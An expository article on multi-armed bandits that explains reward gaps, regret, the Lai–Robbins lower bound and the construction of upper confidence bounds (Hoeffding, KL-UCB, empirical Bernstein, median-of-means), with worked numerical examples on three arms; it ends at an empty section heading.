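# Upper confidence bounds and the estimation of reward gaps by learning agents

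## The bandit problem, reward gaps and regret

The multi-armed bandit is a model of repeated choice. An agent has several options, does not know the average reward of each, and learns about an option only by trying it. Statisticians and computer scientists use the model to study the conflict between trying little-known options and choosing the one that looks best so far. The name comes from slot machines, nicknamed "one-armed bandits", though Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, considered clinical trials a more worthwhile application, with treatments in place of machines and successive patients in place of plays. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, lists later uses, including choosing a headline for a news site, a price for a song and a frequency for a radio.

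Upper confidence bounds are a standard way to handle the conflict between exploration and exploitation. The agent keeps a range of plausible values around each option's observed average and tries the option whose range reaches highest. The same ranges also help the agent estimate the reward gap, which is how much worse one option is than another. The difficulty of a bandit problem depends largely on these gaps.

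### The model and the gap

The stochastic bandit problem has K options, called arms, and T rounds. In each round the agent pulls one arm and receives a reward between 0 and 1. Each arm has its own fixed reward distribution, and each pull is an independent draw from it. The agent knows neither the distributions nor their means. It sees only the reward of the arm it pulled, which is called bandit feedback. Slivkins contrasts this with full feedback, as when an investor buys one stock each morning and by evening can look up how every other stock did too.

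Write μ(a) for the mean reward of arm a, and M for the largest of the K means. The gap of arm a is

Δ(a) = M − μ(a).

For example, suppose a bandit has three arms, A, B and C, each of which gives a reward of either 1 or 0. A gives 1 with probability 0.7, B with probability 0.6 and C with probability 0.4. These probabilities are also the mean rewards, so the gaps are 0 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.3 for C.

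An agent that knew the means would pull A in every round and expect a total of T × 0.7. Regret is the amount by which a real agent falls short of that, in expectation. The choice of arm in a round can depend on past rewards, but the new reward is independent of the past, so a pull of arm a yields μ(a) on average whatever led to it, and costs Δ(a) against the best arm. Each round goes to exactly one arm. One can therefore add up the losses arm by arm instead of round by round, and if n(a) is the expected number of pulls of arm a in T rounds,

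R(T) = Σ Δ(a) × n(a), summed over all arms.

An agent that splits 1,000 rounds evenly over A, B and C has a regret of about 33 from B and 100 from C, or 133 in all. An agent that pulls A 800 times, B 150 times and C 50 times on average has a regret of 15 + 15 = 30. Pulls of A add no regret, so the agent keeps regret low by pulling B and C rarely. It can't calculate its own regret as it goes because regret depends on the gaps, which depend on the unknown means, so it can only estimate the gaps.

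### Two simple rules that fail

The most natural rule, called the greedy rule, is to pull each arm once and then always pull the arm with the highest average so far. Suppose A's first pull gives 0, which has probability 0.3, and at least one of B and C gives 1. A's average is then 0, while the average of any arm that gave 1 always stays above 0, so the rule never returns to A. The probability of this start is 0.3 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.228. The agent may then settle on B, settle on C, or move between the two. Weighting the loss in each case by its probability gives an expected loss of at least 0.032 per round, which makes 324 over 10,000 rounds and about 32,400 over a million. Regret that grows in proportion to T is called linear regret, and it means that the agent's average reward never approaches the best arm's.

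A longer warm-up makes the bad start less likely but still possible. If the agent first pulls every arm five times, the chance that A pays nothing in all five is 0.3⁵, about one in 400, and there are other bad starts. *Garbage In, Reward Out*, a 2018 paper on a bootstrap method that fails in the same way, has a lower bound of this form, in which T is multiplied by a probability that shrinks with every extra warm-up pull. Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?*, study a wider class of sequential decision problems. They find that when the agent does not know the reward function, algorithms that only act greedily on their estimates, with no optimism or forced exploration, also incur linear regret.

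The greedy rule does well in most runs, so its failures are easy to miss. In a worked example from *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021), it has no regret after the first pulls with probability 0.81, but with probability at least 0.01 it never finds the best arm. The average regret comes from the rare bad runs. The paper also proves good guarantees for greedy play with very many arms, but they do not hold with three.

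The problem is missing feedback, since the agent sees only the reward of the arm it pulls. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, point out that if the agent saw every arm's reward in every round, picking the best average would be an ordinary and sound statistical procedure. Liang and colleagues bound its regret in that case by a term of order √(T ln K). The effect of A's unlucky first draw would then fade, because A's average would keep becoming more accurate whether or not the agent pulled A.

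The second simple rule is to explore forever at a fixed rate. With probability ε the agent pulls an arm at random, and otherwise it pulls the one with the best average. It can no longer get stuck, but it keeps exploring even when it has little doubt about which arm is best. In the example, a random pull loses (0 + 0.1 + 0.3)/3 = 0.133 on average, so with ε = 0.1 the agent's expected loss is at least 0.0133 per round. This adds up to at least 133 over 10,000 rounds and over 13,000 in a million. The regret is again linear, as Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002) note in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* before letting ε shrink with time.

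Herbert Robbins found a way between these two in 1952, for two arms. The agent pulls the arm that looks better so far, except at a sparse set of times, fixed in advance, when it must pull the arm it has tried less. The National Academy of Sciences' *Herbert Robbins* (2024), a biographical memoir, notes that this became a prototype for a class of control rules in engineering. If the forced pulls fall on the perfect squares, for example, there are 100 of them in 10,000 rounds and 1,000 in a million. They never end, but their share of the rounds tends to zero, and the average reward tends to that of the best arm. Lai and Robbins observed that the best spacing of the forced pulls depends on the unknown reward distributions, and proposed using the data to set the schedule.

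### The Lai–Robbins lower bound

Lai and Robbins also proved how little exploration an agent can get away with. Their theorem covers every algorithm whose regret, on every instance of the problem, grows more slowly than any power of T, however small the power. For such an algorithm, and for each arm worse than the best, the expected number of pulls is eventually at least about ln T divided by a number that measures how hard it is to tell that arm's rewards from the best arm's. Multiplying by the gaps and adding up gives

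lim inf R(T) / ln T ≥ Σ Δ(a) / KL(μ(a), M), as T → ∞, summed over arms with Δ(a) > 0.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how quickly draws from one distribution reveal that they did not come from another. For arms that pay 0 or 1,

KL(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The condition on the algorithm excludes rules such as always pulling A, which has no regret in the example but linear regret wherever A is not the best arm. Slivkins remarks that without the condition, this rule would be a counterexample.

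Here is what the formula gives for the three arms at T = 10,000, where ln T is about 9.2:

| Arm | Mean | Gap | KL from A | Pulls needed | Regret from those pulls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.0226 | 408 | 40.8 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.192 | 48 | 14.4 |

The total regret is about 55, and at a million rounds it is only about 83. B adds more regret than C, although C is the worse arm, because B takes much longer to rule out.

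The logarithm comes from the agent's need to distinguish the original world from a second one, in which A and C are unchanged but B pays with probability slightly above 0.7 and is now the best arm. Only pulls of B help the agent tell the two worlds apart. After n pulls of B in the original world, the record of rewards is typically about e^(n × KL) times likelier there than in the second world. In the second world, the agent therefore still meets such a record with probability of roughly e^(−n × KL). When it does, it neglects B and loses an amount proportional to T. To keep its regret in the second world below every power of T, the agent must reduce the probability of this mistake to about 1/T, which requires n to be about ln T / KL. With 408 pulls of B, the probability is one in 10,000. Lai and Robbins's proof is a careful version of this argument.

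An arm with a smaller gap needs more pulls because rewards are noisy. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) explains this through the error of an average, which falls like 1/√n after n pulls. A single reward from B has a standard deviation of about 0.49, so after 100 pulls its average is typically off by 0.05, half the gap between A and B. If the gap were half as large, the agent would need four times as many pulls to tell the arms apart equally well, so the number of pulls grows as 1/Δ². The KL divergence is also on the order of Δ². Auer and colleagues use the fact that it is at least 2Δ², and a simpler form of the lower bound in Slivkins uses the fact that it is at most Δ²/(M(1 − M)). These bounds put the multiplier of ln T for B between about 21 and 50, and the exact figure is 44. So an arm with gap Δ needs on the order of ln T / Δ² pulls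 and contributes on the order of ln T / Δ to the regret, at least when the best mean is not close to 0 or 1.

The theorem applies to large T, so the numbers in the table are a guide rather than a strict minimum at 10,000 rounds. For very small gaps the formula gives impossible numbers, such as nearly four million pulls of an arm with mean 0.699 in a run of 10,000 rounds. In 10,000 rounds the agent can't reliably tell that arm from A, but this hardly matters, because pulling the wrong arm in every round would give a regret of only 10.

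### Where the upper bound came from

Lai and Robbins built an algorithm that reaches the lower bound for rewards from several standard families of distributions. At each step, it compares the next arm in rotation with the current leader, which is the arm with the highest estimated mean among those that have had a reasonable share of the pulls so far. If the next arm's upper confidence bound is at least as high as the leader's estimated mean, the algorithm pulls that arm; otherwise it pulls the leader. Chen and colleagues credit Lai and Robbins's paper with the principle of optimism in the face of uncertainty, which means judging an arm by the best value that is still plausible given its data. In 1987, Lai's *Adaptive Treatment Allocation and the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* presented simpler rules of the same type.

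The upper bounds in these rules were generally hard to compute and needed the whole sequence of rewards from an arm. Agrawal's *Sample mean based index policies by O(log n) regret* (1995) replaced them with bounds that depend on an arm's rewards only through their average, though this makes the leading constant in the regret larger in some cases. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer then simplified Agrawal's rule into UCB1, which pulls the arm with the highest upper confidence bound. They proved a logarithmic bound on its regret that holds after any number of rounds and for any reward distributions between 0 and 1. The earlier guarantees held only in the limit. "The UCB algorithm" usually means UCB1 or a close variant.

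All of this assumes that each arm has a fixed mean. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer's proof for UCB1 holds even if the draws are dependent, as long as an arm's expected next reward, given its earlier ones, is always the same number. In the adversarial bandit, even that condition is dropped. *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002) makes no statistical assumptions about the rewards, which may follow any sequence, including one that an opponent designs to mislead the agent. Regret then compares the agent's total reward with that of the best single arm over the whole run, and the gap is no longer a fixed property of an arm. If one arm gives a reward of 1 throughout the first half and 0 throughout the second, and another does the reverse, the difference between their averages is 1 halfway through and 0 at the end.

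### When there are other agents

Most real learners act alongside other agents, which can affect their bandit problem in three ways. Agents can share data, so that each arm's average is based on more pulls than any one agent has made. They can compete for the same arms, as radio transmitters do when two of them choose one frequency and neither gets through, so A may be the best arm for one agent and worthless to the second that picks it. Or their actions can change a learner's rewards directly, as in a game, where the reward from B depends on what the other player does and B's gap changes as that player learns.

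## Building upper and lower confidence bounds

The confidence interval around an arm's observed average should exclude the unknown mean only with a small probability, which the designer sets. It should also be narrow, so that the agent doesn't waste pulls on arms that are plainly worse. For rewards between 0 and 1, the usual starting point is Wassily Hoeffding's 1963 inequality.

### Hoeffding's inequality

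Take n independent draws between 0 and 1 from a distribution with mean μ. Hoeffding's inequality states that for any ε > 0,

P(average − μ ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²),

and the same limit applies to the chance that the average falls short of μ by ε or more.

The proof uses the fact that, for a single draw X and any number λ, the expected value of exp(λ(X − μ)) is at most exp(λ²/8). The draws are independent, so the expected value of exp(λ × the sum of all n deviations) is at most exp(nλ²/8). By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity is at least c times its expected value with probability at most 1/c. If λ is positive and the average exceeds μ by at least ε, the exponential is at least exp(nλε), so the probability of such a deviation is at most exp(nλ²/8 − nλε). Setting λ = 4ε minimizes this bound and gives exp(−2nε²).

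Setting the right-hand side equal to an error probability δ and solving for ε gives the radius:

ε = √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

After 100 draws, with δ = 0.05, the radius is 0.12. The average plus 0.12 is above the true mean with probability at least 95%, the average minus 0.12 is below it with probability at least 95%, and both hold with probability at least 90%. The radius grows slowly as δ shrinks because it depends on δ through a logarithm. Making δ a thousand times smaller only increases the radius to 0.22.

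### When the number of pulls depends on the rewards

Hoeffding's inequality assumes that the sample size n is fixed before the data are seen. In a bandit problem, n depends on the data, because the agent pulls an arm more or less often according to its past rewards.

Slivkins gives a small example of what goes wrong. Suppose the agent pulls arm B in rounds 1 and 2, pulls it in round 3 only if both rewards were 0, and never pulls it again. If B has been pulled three times, the first two rewards must have been 0, so its average reward is at most 1/3, and 0.2 in expectation, although its true mean is 0.6. Conditional on three pulls, the rewards are not independent draws from B's distribution, so the inequality doesn't apply to them.

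We can fix this by treating each arm's rewards as if they were written on a tape before the run starts. The first pull of B reveals the first cell of B's tape, the second pull the second cell, and so on. The agent decides how far along the tape it reads, but not what the cells contain. For any fixed s, the average of the first s cells is an average of s independent draws, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it. If the bound holds for every s that the agent could have reached, it holds for the count the agent did reach, however it chose its pulls.

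By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Before round t an arm has between 1 and t − 1 pulls, so applying the union bound over all possible pull counts increases the error probability by a factor of at most t − 1.

### The radius and its failure probability

Seldin and Lugosi (2017), in *An Improved Parametrization and Analysis of the EXP3++ Algorithm*, set the error probability for each possible count to δ = 1/(K t^α), where α is a constant that the designer chooses. Let N be the number of times the agent has pulled arm a before round t. Hoeffding's radius becomes

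r = √(ln(K t^α) / (2N)) = √(α ln(t K^(1/α)) / (2N)),

and the two bounds are

UCB(a) = average of a + r,  LCB(a) = average of a − r.

Seldin and Lugosi use losses instead of rewards, which makes no difference here because a loss is 1 minus a reward. They also truncate the upper bound at 1 and the lower bound at 0, which keeps the bounds valid because every mean lies between 0 and 1.

The guarantee is that in any round t, for any arm, each of the two bounds fails with probability at most 1/(K t^(α−1)). For the upper bound, failure means that UCB(a) ≤ μ(a). If this happens, then for some s between 1 and t − 1, the average of the first s cells on the arm's tape plus √(ln(K t^α)/(2s)) is at most μ(a). Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of this to 1/(K t^α) for each s. Adding up over s,

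P(UCB(a) ≤ μ(a)) ≤ (t − 1) × 1/(K t^α) ≤ 1/(K t^(α−1)).

The proof for the lower bound is the same with the signs reversed. There are 2K bounds, so the chance that at least one fails in round t is at most 2/t^(α−1). The K inside the logarithm keeps this limit from depending on the number of arms. An agent that compares arms, for example to estimate a gap, relies on the bounds of several arms at once.

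With K = 3, α = 3 and t = 1,000, the logarithm ln(K t^α) is 21.8. The radius is 0.33 after 100 pulls and 0.15 after 500, and each bound fails with probability at most about 3 in 10 million.

The interval narrows as 1/√N. The t in the logarithm makes errors rarer as the run goes on, but it also slowly widens the interval. If the arm still has 100 pulls at round 10,000, its radius has grown from 0.33 to 0.38, while the failure probability has fallen by a factor of 100. The upper bound of a neglected arm therefore keeps rising, so an agent that follows the highest upper bound will eventually try that arm again. The radius grows roughly as √α, while the failure probability falls as 1/t^(α − 1).

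Proofs about a whole run usually add up the failure probabilities over all rounds, and the sum of 1/t^(α−1) is finite only if α is greater than 2. With α = 3, the chance that any of the 2K bounds fails in any round from m onwards is at most the sum of 2/t² over those rounds, which is about 2/m. From round 1,000 onwards, that is 0.002. With α = 2, the terms are 2/t and their sum grows without limit. Between rounds 1,000 and 1,000,000 it is 13.8, which is useless as a limit on a probability because it is greater than 1. Seldin and Lugosi's appendix has a lemma for such sums, but its constant is wrong. The lemma limits the sum of 1/t² from m onwards to 1/(2m), yet for m = 1 the first term alone is 1. A limit of 2/m is correct and follows from their proof.

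### UCB1's radius

The UCB1 algorithm of Auer and colleagues uses the radius √(2 ln t / N). This equals √(4 ln t / (2N)), which is the formula above with α = 4 and without the K. Slivkins writes the same radius as √(α ln t / N) with α = 2, so his α is half of Seldin and Lugosi's. The probability that each bound fails is at most t^(−4) for a fixed count and at most t^(−3) over all counts.

Auer and colleagues needed α = 4 because they compared a worse arm with the best arm and summed the failure probabilities over every pair of counts the two arms could have. There are fewer than t² pairs, each with a failure probability of at most 2t^(−4), so the total is at most 2/t² per round, which has a finite sum over all rounds. Seldin and Lugosi handle each arm's count separately, so α = 3 is enough.

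Leaving K out of the radius matters little when there are few arms. At t = 1,000 and after 100 pulls, UCB1's radius is 0.372, and the radius with α = 4 and K = 3 is 0.379. With a thousand arms and α = 3, the K term makes the radius 15% larger at the same t.

These radii are large compared with typical errors, which are about 0.05 for B's average after 100 pulls. At round 10,000, the intervals of A and B will typically stop overlapping only once both radii are below 0.05. That takes about 5,700 pulls of each arm, or 11,400 in total, which is more than the 10,000 rounds available. The alternatives below reduce this excess width in different ways, and the right choice depends on what the designer knows about the rewards and the length of the run.

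### Known and unknown horizons

If the agent knows in advance that the run will last T rounds, it can use T in place of t. Slivkins uses the radius √(2 ln T / N). For each arm and each count, the average differs from the true mean by more than this radius with probability at most 2/T⁴. Since there are at most T counts and fewer than T arms, all the intervals are correct in all rounds with probability at least 1 − 2/T². The rest of a proof can then assume they are correct. However, the intervals are wider early on. For T = 10,000, the radius after 100 pulls is 0.43 in any round, compared with 0.37 for UCB1 at round 1,000.

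*Why Most Optimism Bandit Algorithms Have the Same Regret Analysis* (2025) requires only that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average reward stays within the confidence radius of the true mean simultaneously for all pull counts up to T. Most UCB-style algorithms use radii that meet this condition, up to constants, so one regret proof covers them all.

It is easy to forget the union bound over counts. Chen and colleagues use the radius √(2 ln(T²/δ) / N) for rewards with normally distributed noise, but they apply the tail bound for a normal average as if the count N were fixed, so they have not proved their stated failure probability of δ/T² per round. Summing over the possible counts gives δ/T instead. The logarithm in their radius is large enough that their bound on the expected number of pulls of a worse arm increases by at most one.

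When the horizon T is unknown, Slivkins lists three remedies. The agent can overestimate T, since an estimate of a million for a run of 10,000 rounds makes the radius only 22% larger. It can replace ln T with ln t, as UCB1 does. It can also restart the algorithm in phases that double in length, each with a known horizon. Restarting works for any algorithm, but throwing away the data after each phase is rarely sensible in practice.

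### Bounds that hold at all times at once

Sometimes the designer wants one error probability to cover the whole future, with no fixed horizon. Chugg and Ramdas (2025), in *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices*, define a confidence sequence as a sequence of intervals that contain the mean at all sample sizes simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. Equivalently, the interval is valid whenever one decides to stop, even if the decision depends on the data.

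A simple way to get a bound that holds at every sample size at once is to split δ over the sample sizes so that the shares add up to no more than δ, as *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) does. For instance, the shares δ/(n(n + 1)) add up to exactly δ, and Hoeffding's radius becomes √(ln(n(n + 1)/δ) / (2n)). After 100 draws with δ = 0.05, this radius is 0.25, about twice the 0.12 for a bound that only has to hold at n = 100.

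Averages after 100 draws and after 101 draws are nearly the same, so a union bound that treats them as separate risks is wasteful. The exponential in Hoeffding's proof offers a way around this. Let S be the sum of the first n deviations from μ, and let W = exp(λS − nλ²/8). W starts at 1, and its expected next value, given everything so far, is never above its present value, like the wealth of a gambler in a game whose odds never favour the gambler. Ville's inequality says that the probability that such a quantity ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, then, for every n at once,

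average − μ < ln(1/δ)/(λn) + λ/8.

For a target sample size m, setting λ = √(8 ln(1/δ)/m) makes the right-hand side equal to Hoeffding's radius at n = m. At other sample sizes it is larger than Hoeffding's radius by a factor of (√(m/n) + √(n/m))/2. Over a block in which n doubles, with m at the geometric middle, the excess never exceeds 1.5%. The agent can therefore add up failure probabilities over blocks of counts instead of single counts. Up to round 1,000 there are ten such blocks (1, 2–3, 4–7, ..., 512–1,023). In the example with K = 3 and α = 3, this cuts the radius after 100 pulls from 0.33 to 0.29 at the same failure probability.

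*The KL-UCB Algorithm for Bounded Stochastic Bandits and Beyond* (Garivier and Cappé, 2011) uses a version of this trick, known as peeling. It multiplies the error probability e^(−L) of a single count by about e × L × ln t, instead of by t as in the plain union bound. Here e is 2.718 and L is the logarithm in the radius, such as ln(K t^α). In the example, this factor is 410 instead of 999 at round 1,000, which makes little difference, but at round 1,000,000 it is about 1,600 instead of a million. With the smaller factor, the failure probabilities have a finite sum for any α above 1. The threshold α > 2 came from the plain union bound.

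Blocks can shrink the radius only so far. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the average of n independent draws with variance σ² fluctuates on the scale σ√(2 ln ln n / n), which *Gaussian-efficient nonasymptotic confidence sets for unbounded means* (2026) takes as its benchmark. A radius that is a fixed multiple of 1/√n therefore eventually fails with probability 1, unless the rewards have no variance. Giving the k-th block a share of δ proportional to 1/k² produces the right growth, with ln ln n in the radius instead of ln n, because k is about the logarithm of n.

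The double logarithm helps less in practice than its rate suggests. Chugg and Ramdas compare their interval, whose width shrinks like √(ln n / n), with one by Howard and colleagues that has the ideal √(ln ln n / n) rate. The Chugg and Ramdas interval is narrower except at extremely large sample sizes, and up to about a million observations it is the tightest they found with an explicit formula for tracking a changing mean. The blocks add constants to the width, and the slower growth of ln ln n makes up for them only at very large sample sizes.

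An interval with a fixed δ suits a one-time decision, such as when to stop a trial and name the better treatment, but it works poorly for an agent that must keep earning rewards. The best arm's interval is wrong with probability up to δ. Because its radius depends only on how often that arm has been pulled, the interval stays the same while the agent pulls other arms. The agent may then never return to the best arm, as can happen under the greedy rule. To avoid this, δ has to shrink as the run gets longer, which the t in Seldin and Lugosi's radius achieves.

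### Rewards near 0 or 1

Hoeffding's radius is the same whether the average is 0.5 or 0.01, but an arm that pays 0 or 1 and almost always pays 0 has a much less noisy average. Clicks on advertisements are the typical case. Garivier and Cappé's KL-UCB algorithm takes this into account by using the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the Lai–Robbins bound. The upper bound is the largest q between the average and 1 for which

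N × KL(average, q) ≤ ln t + c ln ln t.

Their proof uses c = 3, but they recommend c = 0 in practice. q has no closed-form formula, but a few steps of Newton's method find it because the divergence increases steadily as q moves away from the average. The lower bound is the smallest q that satisfies the same condition, instead of the largest.

The bound is valid for all rewards between 0 and 1, not only for rewards of 0 or 1. Because exp(λx) is convex, it lies below the straight line joining its endpoints at x = 0 and x = 1. Among all distributions on that range with mean μ, the expected value of exp(λX) is therefore largest for the one that takes only the values 0 and 1. Using this value in Hoeffding's proof, instead of the simpler exp(λ²/8), gives the error probability exp(−n × KL). Since the divergence is at least 2ε² for a difference of ε, the resulting interval is never wider than Hoeffding's.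 *Kullback-Leibler upper confidence bounds for optimal sequential allocation* (2012) describes UCB as KL-UCB with the divergence replaced by 2ε², and shows that KL-UCB has the smaller guaranteed regret for bounded rewards.

Here are the two intervals after 100 pulls at round 1,000, with ln t = 6.9 as the threshold for both:

| Average | Hoeffding interval | KL interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.314 to 0.686 | 0.320 to 0.680 |
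| 0.05 | 0 to 0.236 | 0.005 to 0.172 |
| 0.01 | 0 to 0.196 | 0.000 to 0.098 |

In the middle of the range, KL and Hoeffding bounds are almost the same. Near the edge, the KL interval is lopsided and can be half as wide, and the reduction in pulls is even larger. If the best arm has a mean of 0.1, in theory an agent using KL bounds can give up on an arm of mean 0.01 after about 14 ln t pulls, compared with about 62 ln t using Hoeffding's bound. For arm B, with A as the best arm, KL bounds reduce the number of pulls by only about 12%.

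Garivier and Cappé tested KL-UCB and UCB on ten arms with means of 0.1, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01, over 50,000 simulated runs of up to 20,000 rounds. KL-UCB's regret was about equal to the Lai–Robbins lower bound, and UCB's was much higher. With two arms of means 0.9 and 0.8, KL-UCB should in theory pull the worse arm about half as often as UCB, but the measured advantage was smaller. They also tried exact binomial intervals, which are the tightest possible for rewards of 0 and 1, and found only a slight improvement over KL-UCB.

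### Radii based on the variance

KL bounds treat every arm as if it paid only 0 or 1. This is wasteful for an arm whose rewards cluster in the middle of the range, say always between 0.4 and 0.6. For such arms the agent can estimate the variance along with the mean. Chen and colleagues give a form of the empirical Bernstein inequality, which for n draws between 0 and 1 says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average is within

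√(2V ln(4/δ) / (n − 1)) + 7 ln(4/δ) / (3(n − 1))

of the mean, where V is the variance observed in the sample. The union over counts works here as before.

The first term is small when V is small. The second term accounts for the possibility that the sample missed rare, extreme rewards, which would make V too low. This second term shrinks faster than the first as draws accumulate, but it is large when there are few draws. Suppose the observed variance is 0.01 and δ = 0.001. After 100 draws, the empirical Bernstein radius is 0.24, which is wider than the Hoeffding radius of 0.19. The two are equal at around 160 draws. After 1,000 draws, the Bernstein radius is 0.03 and the Hoeffding radius is 0.06.

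In a bandit problem, this second term may never shrink to zero for the worse arms. UCB-V, an algorithm built on such a bound, adds 3 ln t / N to the radius. Garivier and Cappé point out that a good agent pulls a worse arm a number of times roughly proportional to ln t, so ln t / N does not go to zero. If the agent pulled B only 44 ln t times, the Lai–Robbins minimum, the term would stay at about 0.07, most of B's gap. UCB-V performed disappointingly in their simulations for this reason.

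Auer and colleagues had already proposed a variance-based radius without that term, in an algorithm they called UCB1-TUNED:

√((ln t / N) × min(1/4, V + √(2 ln t / N))).

UCB1-TUNED beat UCB1 in essentially all of the experiments by Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, but they couldn't prove a regret bound for it. They averaged their results over 100 runs. Garivier and Cappé found that averages over 1,000 runs or fewer were unreliable and made UCB1-TUNED in particular look better than it is, because its losses are concentrated in rare bad runs. Over 50,000 runs with two arms, it was slightly worse than KL-UCB, and there were signs that its bad runs are not under control. It did far better than KL-UCB when the rewards ranged from 0 to 10 and were mostly small. A designer who can tolerate an occasional very bad run might still choose it.

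Variance matters even more when errors accumulate over several steps within a round. In *Beyond Monotonicity*, Harada, Kawase and Sumita (2026) study agents that observe up to n random quantities in sequence each round, with a total reward of at most 1. The variances of the steps then also add up to at most 1. Under a condition on how complicated the values of the later steps are, confidence sets that use the variance give a regret bound that grows like √n, rather than the bound proportional to n that comes from adding up errors without regard to variance.

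### Unbounded and heavy-tailed rewards

Every radius so far assumes that the range of rewards is known. If rewards lie between 0 and 10 instead of 0 and 1, Hoeffding's radius is ten times as large. If rewards have no limit, the data alone can't provide an upper bound on the mean. Suppose an arm gives a reward of 2 million with probability one in a million and otherwise gives 0. Its mean is 2, but an agent that pulls it 1,000 times sees only zeros with probability 0.999. The same would be true if the large reward were 2 billion, which would make the mean 2,000.

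Chugg and Ramdas note that for unbounded data the designer must know in advance a limit on some moment or on the tails of the distribution. The most convenient case is a sub-Gaussian reward, whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with a known standard deviation σ. The radius is then √(2σ² ln(1/δ) / n). Setting σ = 1/2 gives Hoeffding's radius, and σ = 1 gives Chen and colleagues' radius. For rewards that follow a known family, KL-UCB uses a different divergence. Garivier and Cappé give x/q − 1 − ln(x/q) for exponential rewards and q − x + x ln(x/q) for Poisson counts, where x is the observed average.

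The plain average works poorly when rewards have heavier tails. If the designer knows only that the variance is at most v, Chebyshev's inequality gives the radius √(v/(δn)), where δ is not inside a logarithm. For v = 1/4, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.001, the radius is 0.5, compared with 0.06 from Hoeffding's inequality.

The agent can recover the logarithmic dependence on 1/δ by replacing the average with a median of averages. It splits the n rewards into g equal groups and takes the median of the group averages. By Chebyshev's inequality, each group's average is within 2√(vg/n) of the mean with probability at least 3/4. The median is further away only if at least half of the group averages are. Since the groups are independent, this has probability at most exp(−g/8) by Hoeffding's inequality. With g = 8 ln(1/δ), the radius is √(32 v ln(1/δ) / n). For v = 1/4 this is four times Hoeffding's radius,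 so the median is a poor choice when the rewards have a known, modest range, but it is better when a few enormous rewards could dominate the average.

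## Choosing actions with the upper bound, and what it costs

Once the agent has a radius, the UCB algorithm takes four steps:

1. Pull each arm once.
2. For each arm, add the radius to the observed average.
3. Pull the arm with the highest sum. If several arms tie, any of them will do.
4. Update that arm's average and count, and go back to step 2.

The calculations in this section use the radius √(2 ln T / N) with T = 10,000 rounds, so the radius is 4.29/√N. The table shows a possible start to a run on arms A, B and C, in which the first three pulls give 0 from A, 1 from B and 1 from C. The greedy rule gets stuck after this start.

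| Round | Upper bound of A | Upper bound of B | Upper bound of C | Pull | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.29 | 5.29 | 5.29 | B (tie) | 1 |
| 5 | 4.29 | 4.03 | 5.29 | C | 0 |
| 6 | 4.29 | 4.03 | 3.53 | A | 1 |
| 7 | 3.53 | 4.03 | 3.53 | B | 0 |
| 8 | 3.53 | 3.14 | 3.53 | A (tie) | 1 |

In round 6 the agent returns to A, although A has given no reward and B has given a reward of 1 twice. The agent has pulled A only once, so A's radius is still 4.29, which outweighs the difference in the averages.

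These early bounds are far above 1, the largest mean any arm could have. An arm's radius doesn't drop below 1 until its 19th pull, while the averages can differ by at most 1. The agent therefore takes the arms almost in turn for the first fifty rounds or so, and the averages start to affect its choices only as the radii shrink. Because this radius uses T instead of t, an arm's upper bound doesn't change while the agent pulls other arms. The agent returns to that arm when the leading arms' bounds have fallen to its level.

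### Why a worse arm gets few pulls

Suppose for now that all the confidence bounds hold, and that the agent pulls a worse arm a. Its upper bound must then be at least as high as the best arm's, which is at least M. Its observed average is at most μ(a) + r, where r is its radius, so its upper bound is at most μ(a) + 2r. Putting these together,

M ≤ UCB(best arm) ≤ UCB(a) ≤ μ(a) + 2r,

and therefore Δ(a) ≤ 2r. Once the radius is below half the gap, the agent can pull the arm again only if a bound has failed: either the best arm's upper bound is below M, or arm a's lower bound is above μ(a).

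The radius √(2 ln T / N) is at least Δ/2 as long as N is at most 8 ln T / Δ². With this radius, all the intervals are correct in all rounds with probability at least 1 − 2/T², as the union bound over arms and counts showed. In the remaining cases the agent pulls the arm at most T times, which adds at most 2/T to the expected count. So

n(a) ≤ 8 ln T / Δ(a)² + 1 + 2/T.

Multiplying by the gaps and adding up gives

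R(T) ≤ Σ (8 ln T / Δ(a) + 2Δ(a)), summed over arms with Δ(a) > 0.

In the example, the bound is 7,368 pulls of B and 819 of C, which gives a regret of at most about 980. Auer and colleagues' theorem for UCB1, whose radius uses ln t, has the same leading term and a slightly larger constant term. The Lai–Robbins formula gave a regret of 55 for the same arms. The UCB bound and the Lai–Robbins formula both grow like ln T / Δ, so UCB has the right dependence on run length and on the gaps, but its bound is nearly 18 times larger.

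Like the Lai–Robbins formula, the bound becomes useless when a gap is very small. Chen and colleagues deal with this by splitting the arms at some threshold d. All the arms with gaps below d together cost at most T × d, since there are only T rounds. Each of the others costs at most about 8 ln T / d. The total is at most T × d + 8K ln T / d plus a small constant, and d = √(8K ln T / T) makes this smallest, at

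√(32 K T ln T).

This regret bound holds whatever the gaps are. For three arms, it is about 2,970 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.30 per round, which is not very informative. Over a million rounds, it is about 36,400, or 0.036 per round.

No algorithm can guarantee a worst-case regret of lower order than √(KT). If the gaps are around √(K/T), then even T/K pulls of each arm leave estimation errors as large as the gaps, and an agent that can't find the best arm loses about √(K/T) per round, or about √(KT) over T rounds. UCB's worst-case regret bound is larger by a factor of order √(ln T).

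### How many pulls the algorithm makes

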